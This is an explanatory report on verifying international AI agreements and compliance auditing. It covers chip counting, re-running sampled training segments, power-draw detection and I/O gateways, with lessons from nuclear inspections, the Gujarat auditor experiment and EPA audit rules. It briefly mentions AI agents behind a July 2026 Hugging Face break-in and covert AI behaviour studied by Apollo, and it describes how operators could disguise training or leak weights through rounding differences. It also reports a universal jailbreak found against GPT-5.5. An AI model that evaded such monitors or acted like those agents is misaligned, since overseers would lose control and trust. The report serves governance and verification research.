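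Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any place on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take swipe samples at other locations to look for undeclared work. Managed access applies here too. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, then stopped.

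In 1993 the IAEA used its existing power to request a special inspection of an undeclared site in North Korea. Its analysis of North Korean plutonium did not match the country's account of how it had made the material, and American satellite images showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. North Korea refused to let inspectors in and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

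In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told journalists in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. How the group knew is disputed, and Western intelligence agencies may already have been watching Natanz. Analysts at an American research institute then used commercial satellite images to identify Natanz as an enrichment plant, and the IAEA's head visited in February 2003. The rules Iran had accepted at the time didn't require it to report a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building the plant was not clearly a violation. But inspectors later found uranium imports and experiments that Iran should have declared.

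Inspectors are good at checking what a state has declared, and their measurements can sometimes show that a declaration is false, as in North Korea and Syria. Finding hidden sites has usually required defectors, exiles, satellites or foreign intelligence, and in Syria it took a change of government.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

Inspections of AI data centres could begin with very simple equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. They argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to chip factories to check how many chips are made, and to AI developers to interview staff and examine records of training runs.

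Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, because counting serial numbers involves no measurement error, so the count should match the records exactly. An inspector who looked for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would usually expose a data centre that had secretly sent 1% of its chips elsewhere.

It is harder to say how many missing chips would matter. Plutonium's significant quantity depends on the physics of a bomb, which doesn't change, but the figure for chips would depend on the restriction. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, 1,000 H100s might be a sensible figure, since they could reach that limit within months. Under the strictest proposal, the figure might be only 16. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 chips were missing from 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000.

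The right limit on training computation would also fall over time. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a capable model, and they want regulators to be able to lower the limits quickly. Inspectors would then have to check more chips each time or accept a greater risk of missing a violation.

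A state's first declaration is another weakness, because nobody has a complete record of who owns the existing chips. If the state leaves some out, every later count can still balance, as the counts of Syria's declared chemicals did. Comparing the declaration with chip factories' sales records would help.

### What a visit to a data centre can't establish

Counting chips is more exact than estimating their number from satellite images, but neither method shows what the chips have computed. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two kinds of limit that regulators might set: 10^20 operations a second for a group of chips, and 10^25 operations in total for a training run. Inspectors could check the first by counting chips, since it corresponds to about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit format. But at 40% of their maximum rate, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in just under three days. If inspectors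 gave 120 hours' notice, as the OPCW does for most chemical plants, the operator could start and finish a forbidden run before they arrived.

Inspectors would find very little evidence of a prohibited training run in a data centre. Enriched uranium leaves particles on surfaces for years, but training a model leaves no such residue. The chips' memory holds only their current work, and an operator can switch them from training a model to answering users' questions in seconds. The operator can also delete or move the activity logs and saved copies of the model. Electricity records would show only that the chips were busy, which they normally are.

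Cameras and seals can still detect physical changes. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so if an agreement restricted those connections, a camera could record someone rewiring the racks, but not changing the software. To detect a software change, monitors would have to measure the chips' work as it happens or keep records that the operator can't alter (see the next section).

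Staff would remember a large training run even if the files were gone. Assad's former weapons experts told the OPCW about the cylinders near Aleppo, and engineers could reveal a training run in interviews in the same way. But the Syrian experts spoke after their government had fallen, and an engineer takes a much greater risk by speaking while their employer or government still has power over them.

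AI companies would want managed access for the same reasons chemical companies do. Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers without seeing any code or model weights, so a company should have little reason to object. Records of training runs are much more sensitive, because they could help a competitor build the same model. The OPCW's instrument can keep a company's recipe hidden because it checks samples against a fixed library of chemicals. Nobody has a comparable library of forbidden computations, and a forbidden training run may differ from a permitted one only in size.

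Large data centres, at least, are few enough to inspect regularly. With 200 visits a year, inspectors could reach each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW every two to seven years on average, far more often than the OPCW reaches an ordinary chemical plant. An agreement could also station inspectors permanently at the largest sites, so that advance notice would no longer be a problem there.

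For undeclared sites, an AI agreement would need something that states are more willing to use than a challenge inspection. One option is to give each side a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, so that requesting one is routine and not an accusation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at first allowed the United States and the Soviet Union up to 20 such inspections a year each, although only at listed sites. Inspectors with a tip about a secret data centre would also have to arrive quickly. A thousand H100s fit in about 125 servers, which a few lorries could take away overnight, though the cooling equipment and power supply would be much harder to remove.

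## Checking what declared AI chips are used for

Inspectors can count every chip in a data centre and still not know what the chips have computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the monitor two tasks. The first is to check that the operator did the work it declared and that the rules permit that work. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, either on chips the monitor already knows about or at secret sites, which satellites and sales records may reveal.

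Suppose a company declares that it spent a month training a weather model on 10,000 chips. It may never have trained that model, it may have trained it on forbidden data, or it may have finished in 25 days and used the other five for a secret project. A violator needs only one of these to go unnoticed, so the arrangement is no more reliable than its least reliable check. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, because measurement errors could hide smaller violations.

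### Signed records, network traffic and power

A chip can log its own work. A feature called secure boot makes it run only approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced a model, then sign the log with a secret key inside the chip, as in location verification. No other method gives such a complete view of the work. But the operator has physical access to the chip for years, and chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in similar Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

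A network tap is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips, or between the data centre and the outside world. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so their traffic reveals a lot about the work. Technicians can add some taps to existing data centres, but tapping every link between neighbouring chips would require new versions of proprietary hardware. Encrypted traffic is of little use to the monitor unless the operator shares the key.

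Sensors outside a chip can measure its power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. If the monitor owns and protects the sensors, the operator's software can't falsify their readings. But the sensors measure only physical effects of the computation, so the monitor has to infer what the chip is computing.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations. It saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. A check could then go as follows:

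1. The operator seals its log. For each segment it calculates a hash, a short code derived from the saved model, the training data and the software. Any change to these would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. The operator gives the monitor only the hashes.
2. The monitor picks segments at random.
3. The operator sends the full records of those segments to a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides help to guard. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes and repeats the training from the start of each segment.
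4. The cluster compares its result with the copy of the model that the operator saved at the end of the segment, and tells the monitor only whether they agree.

The operator has to seal the log before it learns which segments the monitor will pick, so it can't correct those records afterwards.

If 1% of the segments never ran, the chips had time for 10^23 operations of something else. By the random-check formula, a monitor who checks 300 segments has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. Repeating those 300 takes 3% of the original computation, or about nine days' work for 1,000 H100s. Shorter segments reduce the computation needed, because the number of checks depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the total number of segments. With 100,000 segments, the same 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the training, but the operator would have to save ten times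 as many copies of the model.

A match is strong evidence but not proof. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fabricate results it never computed, and they list better tests for detecting such fabrication among the unsolved research problems. Once the monitor trusts the records, checking whether the work was permitted is easier, because the same cluster can test the declared model and its data against the rules.

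### Why honest results can differ

Even when the operator is honest, two runs of the same program may give slightly different results, because chips round numbers as they go. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. AI chips split very long sums into parts that they add separately. A different type of chip, or a different number of user requests in the same batch, can change the order of the additions.

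Rounding differences can grow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. If a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the answer may change too. Differences can also grow in training, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

A monitor who insists on an exact match will therefore accuse honest operators, but tolerating differences gives dishonest operators some room to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) argues that the differences can be nearly eliminated. Many systems already give identical answers when the chips, software and batch size are the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that gives the same result for a given input whatever the batch, supposedly with little loss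 of speed.

The operator would have to log all these details, and the trusted cluster would need the same type of chip or an exact software imitation of it. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so imitation would be practical only for very small samples.

### Accounting for every operation

Re-running can confirm that declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, the monitor estimates everything the chips did and subtracts what the operator declared:

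unexplained computation = measured computation − declared computation.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the operator uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 operations.

If the measurement could be off by 5%, about 5 × 10^23 operations could go unexplained, as many as 500 of the chips perform in that month. A hidden training run of that size would be a twentieth of a 10^25 limit, or half of the 10^24 limit in the strictest proposal. If the same error occurred every month, a hidden run could reach 10^24 operations in two months and 10^25 in about 20. At a site with 200,000 chips, a 5% error would be enough to hide a run of 10^25 operations in one month.

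Research experiments can be much smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation which found that around half of the algorithmic improvements behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took about 10^21 operations or less to develop. The 5% gap leaves room for 500 experiments of that size, and the monitor would have to reduce its error to 0.01% to rule out even one. Compute accounting can therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs, but not a ban on AI research.

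Even a 5% error is optimistic if the monitor relies on a power meter, because the same amount of energy can correspond to very different amounts of computation. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold between kinds of operation, depending mainly on the number format. Within a single format, it still varied about twofold depending on the values being multiplied.

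Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. Their energy limit is

greatest hidden work = (uncertainty in declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

The overhead is the power a chip uses when it isn't computing. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, a violator could hide work equal to 116% of an A100's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. It assumes every uncertainty favours the violator at once, which may be impossible in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that still hid at least 41%.

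The limit falls to 5.9% if the monitor can re-run the declared work and the operator accepts the tightest of the other restrictions considered. These are percentages of full capacity, which is about 2.6 × 10^25 operations a month at the example site. There, 5.9% would be 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month, three times the gap calculated above, and 41% would be just over 10^25. Other chips may give different figures. A power meter is a weak check by itself, but re-running makes it much more useful because the monitor learns how much energy the declared work should have taken.

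### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a chip does than how much. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their software distinguished training from answering requests and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The main sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the model's weights.

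Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested whether software could detect each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may not work as well against a new one.

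Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that doesn't require the monitor to anticipate disguises. Kimpson trained software only on an H200's current during declared work, and it flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among answers to requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

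At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the chip was in use for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, whereas a large training run uses thousands of chips.

The method also depends on honest and complete recordings of the declared work. If a recording leaves out a permitted task, constant alarms make the mistake obvious. But if the recording is dishonest, the software may miss hidden training and give no sign that it is failing. Kimpson therefore recommends that the monitor witness the recordings and regularly test the equipment with work known to be forbidden.

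A single power meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examine this option in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Training repeats the same steps, so the site's power use rises and falls at a regular rate, and their software searches for that pattern. They have tested it only on simulated data.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

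Cankaya and colleagues propose to monitor a data centre's connections to the outside world instead of each chip. All traffic would pass through a gateway that hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the monitor. The operator would keep the data, and a trusted cluster would later check a random sample by re-running the declared work, as with the training segments.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the data centre, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. A model that can't leave the building or answer anyone outside is much less useful to its developer. The gateway also standardises the technical labels and timing of the traffic so that they can't carry hidden messages.

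The rounding problem is the main weakness here too. If the monitor tolerates small differences in a model's answers, those differences could carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. They assume that every chip is answering requests at full speed and that the operator controls all the answers. Inspectors would also have to make sure the site had no other connection.

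The gateway exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so the target is plausible. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the full design still needs testing, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

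### How much of this exists

The most mature of these technologies is Confidential Computing, which lets several parties feed secret data into a chip that runs only a program they have all approved. Nvidia already offers it on AI chips. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, to run safety tests on confidential material. Programmers can also download a limited tool for producing signed records of how a model was made. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could defeat current versions of Confidential Computing.

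The current probes are laboratory prototypes that have worked on single chips. The gateway and the whole-site power detector have worked only in simulation. Trusted clusters that rival governments would both accept, and taps on every link between chips, were still only designs when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They thought operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Staff interviews and reports could start sooner because they need no new technology.

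Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option that needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. Chips would be placed in groups of a fixed size, such as 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the wiring instead of the computation. Such a site couldn't do permitted large training runs either, so this option suits only data centres that exist to answer requests.

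### Objections to monitoring the chips

AI companies would worry first about theft. Fully checking a training run requires giving the trusted cluster the model weights, data and code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the monitor supply and run the chips in the cluster while the operator controls the building around them, including every cable and everyone who leaves. The cluster could then receive a great deal of information but send out only a short answer. Someone might still bribe a guard, but companies already run that risk in their own data centres. The proposal is good in principle, but nobody has yet shown that such a facility works between rivals.

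Governments would also distrust whoever made the monitoring equipment. A Chinese operator might suspect that an American device was built for spying or sabotage, and an American monitor might suspect that a Chinese one was built to hide violations. Both sides could agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they match it. But a survey by Ilhan and others, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a very capable adversary.

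Their gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the monitor receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. To generate random numbers for the gateway, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result. This is the most convincing reply to the distrust, but it covers only the gateway, not the chips' own security features.

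Cost is harder to judge because most of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. Monitoring only the largest sites would also reduce the cost, but it would miss small ones.

The objection that has been answered least well is that monitors could abuse their power. Scher's list of checks for declared chips includes reviewing what people use AI models for, to look for forbidden research. Monitors could use the same access for political surveillance. Some proposals would also lock chips unless they receive regular approval, and whoever gives the approval could shut down a rival's data centres during a dispute.

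Baker and colleagues suggest restricting monitoring to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to agree before anyone disables a chip. In another version, the operator's own chips would issue the approvals. The monitor could see these approvals but not refuse them, so it could not shut down a data centre. The limits on surveillance are mostly rules, which a government that controls the system could later change.

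## Auditors and the question of who pays them

Governments often leave compliance checks to private auditors, who visit a company, examine its records or take measurements, and certify whether it follows the rules. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client, much as a chip supplier that reports a suspicious customer may lose a sale.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether changing auditors' incentives would make them more honest (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed those incentives.

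### What Gujarat's auditors reported

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator re-certified audit teams every two years, and a team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

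But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants and auditors told the researchers that some auditors charged as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, for a report. The average price was around 24,000 rupees, but the three visits and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

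Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors, to find out how much the plants polluted. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler chimney), but the colleges found that 59% did.

The auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found just 19% in that range. The auditors' cluster was therefore probably not just the result of plants cleaning up only as much as they had to. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a plausible number without measuring anything.

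Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The re-checked plants were not a random sample, but this probably made little difference. The colleges found 56% of readings at those plants within the limit, and a later survey that did not select plants in that way found 57%.

The regulator already suspected the reports were unreliable, so it gave them only a cursory review. Plants went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing in part that the regulator never followed up on them.

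### The experiment

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
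- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each plant has a 20% chance of a re-check, but each auditor visits several plants, so an auditor who files false readings at many of them is likely to have at least one re-checked. If the re-checks are independent and an auditor files false readings at ten plants, the chance that the colleges re-check at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

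Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems over the two years and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. So the result can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system.

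### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audit, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. For organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average plant was at 191, so it could have made this cut and still been far above the legal limit of 30.

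That helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may have been chance. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

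The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had broken the limits before. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

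The new system also did nothing about plants that submitted no audit, which made up about 30% of both groups. The dirtiest plants may be the most likely to skip the audit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. According to their later summary, the Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015. The researchers had warned that the effect might weaken over time, for example if those doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

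### Automatic instruments and predictable schedules

Another way to get honest readings is to automate the measurement. China did this with its city air monitors, which local officials had run and the central government relied on for pollution data. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the pollution reported just before and just after automation at 654 stations in 123 cities, using news reports to find the exact date of the change in each city.

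When cities automated their air monitors, reported levels of PM10, the particles small enough to breathe in, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had been about 26% too low. Real pollution is unlikely to jump in each city on the day its monitors change, so the old figures were almost certainly biased. The jump alone can't show how much of the difference was deliberate, because new equipment may also read differently. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably led some of them to take too few precautions.

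Accurate readings can still give a misleading picture if the operator knows when they will be taken. Many American air monitors record only one day in six, on a fixed schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Polluters were cutting back briefly on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking federal limits.

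Suppose pollution is 100 on five days and 90 on the sixth, the only day the monitor runs. The true average is about 98, but the official record shows 90.

Local governments may have helped arrange this. Zou found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. The American Economic Association notes that the places with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing, although this doesn't prove that those industries caused the gaps.

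Whoever runs a monitor can switch it off at a convenient time. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspicious gaps and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas. The federal Acid Rain Program has a good remedy, which Zou described on Resources Radio. If a power plant has too much missing data, the program fills the gaps with the highest reading from the recent past, so switching off the monitor makes the plant look worse. Zou says very little data goes missing there.

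Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls just for the day. The unannounced re-checks made this harder. The sampling tubes at refinery fences avoid the problem by collecting air continuously.

### Audits of American chemical plants

The EPA's Risk Management Program covers American sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Since 1996, those with more than minimal risks have had to audit their compliance every three years, and they may use their own staff. The EPA and the federal board that investigates chemical accidents have found that poor audits made some accidents worse.

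A 2024 rule requires an outside auditor in three situations, as EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains:

- The site has had a reportable accident, such as a release that injured people or caused significant damage.
- The EPA or a state agency that runs the program orders an audit because conditions at the site could lead to a release.
- A previous outside audit did not meet the standards for competence or independence.

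The US federal regulation *Third-party audits* (eCFR) requires auditors to act impartially, gain nothing from the outcome except their fee, and sign a conflict-of-interest statement. They may not take a job with the company for two years after the audit. Only the lead auditor and colleagues from the same firm have to meet these independence standards, and the rest of the team may include the site's own employees.

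But the company still chooses the auditor, pays the fee, and decides whether the auditor qualifies as independent. The rule includes none of the four changes made in Gujarat. In one respect it is weaker than Gujarat's old system, because the auditor gives the report to the company and the rule doesn't require anyone to send it to the EPA. The company has 90 days to decide how to respond to each finding and must give the results to its board.

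The rule has some protections that may matter. The auditor must disclose significant changes between the draft and final reports, which makes it harder for a company to have a bad finding quietly removed. A senior executive must certify the company's response under penalty of law. Chemical companies also have more reason to want an honest audit than Gujarat's polluters did, because an explosion can destroy their own plant.

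### Industry's objections and the 2026 proposal

Industry commenters objected to the burden of outside audits and said that qualified auditors would be hard to find. The cost objection is weak. In February 2026 the EPA, under the new administration, proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule and estimated that this would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. Changes to the audit requirement account for only $1.9 million to $7.5 million of that, or about 3% at most.

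A better objection is that auditors may be scarce. Few people understand both the chemistry and the regulations, and some of them may be put off by the two-year ban on later employment, which covers every site the audited company owns. The EPA admits that it has no data on whether there are enough auditors, and it also has none on whether the ban makes audits more honest.

The EPA adopted a requirement for outside audits in 2017, dropped it in 2019 and restored it in 2024. The 2026 proposal offers two options. The first would drop the requirement again, leaving outside audits only where the EPA requires them in settlements with violators. The second would keep the requirement for sites with two reportable accidents in five years, but end it after ten years unless the evidence justified continuing it. The second option would also require the results to go to the EPA, and would remove the two-year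 employment ban and the duty to inform the board.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the EPA defends its proposal by pointing out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule. This decline doesn't show whether outside audits would have prevented some of the 81 accidents in 2023.

The second option is meant to settle the question by collecting data, but the EPA could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the comparison it describes. The agency would compare each site's accidents before and after the audit. Because sites would enter the program right after an unusually bad period, many would improve even if the audit did nothing. Of 801 sites that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 65% had no other accident within ten years.

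The EPA could avoid this problem by choosing at random which eligible sites get an outside auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But only 57 sites had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023, so even a ten-year trial would probably detect only a large effect.

The 2024 rule was still law in June 2026, and outside audits were due to become mandatory on 10 May 2027. DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026) reports that a court case against the rule is on hold while the EPA decides. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final decision before the end of the year (*EPA proposes significant revisions to risk management program regulations*, 2026).

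### How to set up an audit

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the four changes work in combination, at least for pollution in two Indian cities. It can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and doubted that some would work alone. For example, if a common fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

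Random re-checks have the best support of the four changes. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients in that group had a surprise re-check, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Re-checks are also the only change that lets a regulator find out whether the others are working, and without them nobody would have known that 59% of plants were over the limit.

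There is some evidence for paying auditors by accuracy. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such rise under the old one. The researchers did not choose at random who got bonuses, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. A higher fee probably achieves little without checks, since an auditor can keep the money without reporting more accurately. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

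There is a good case for not letting operators choose and pay their own auditors, although nobody has isolated the effect of that change. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but the comparison was not an experiment.

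The Gujarat evidence for requiring auditors to report to the regulator is indirect, because auditors in both groups had to do so. Under the old system, the requirement achieved almost nothing, since the reports were false and the regulator ignored them. Under the new system, the plants that cleaned up were those the regulator was most likely to punish. They would have had much less reason to clean up if the reports had stayed in their own files.

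Rotation has the weakest support. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and false reports were still common, probably because the next firm also had to please the plant. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation for auditors of company accounts, but Congress left it out of its 2002 reform. When the work is complicated, as it is with company accounts or AI developers, rotation also forces each new auditor to learn the business from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases a regulator could assign an auditor for several years at a time.

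## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant and depended on the plant for their fee. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for a different kind of auditor, called an embedded evaluator, who is independent but works inside the company with continuing access to its systems or staff. These evaluators stay for weeks or months, and some refuse payment. But they still need the company's permission to come in, and the company has a say in what they see and publish.

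### Testing, auditing and investigating

An outside evaluator may test a model, audit whether the company follows its own safety rules, or investigate an incident. People often call all three "evaluation", but each needs different access and can reveal different violations.

Testers give a model tasks and record what it does. They need to query the model, preferably with its safeguards switched off and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) visible. Tests can reveal that a model is capable of something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or that its safeguards don't prevent misuse. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

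Outside evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one released to the public. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked.

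Testing a finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, had an interest in saying this because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports its argument, since the agents responsible acted during development, when no test of a finished product could have caught them.

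Auditors compare what a company did with what it promised. They need private documents, internal data and interviews with staff to do this. They could find that the company skipped a test, passed a danger threshold without taking the steps it had promised, or misled the public.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this kind of work at Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, in which it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

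METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the review also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development. People who read only the public version could not have known how close the private estimate was to two.

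This still falls short of finding a violation, because the exact threshold was unclear. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the reviewers at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A company and its auditor can disagree in good faith about a threshold unless the rule specifies how to measure it.

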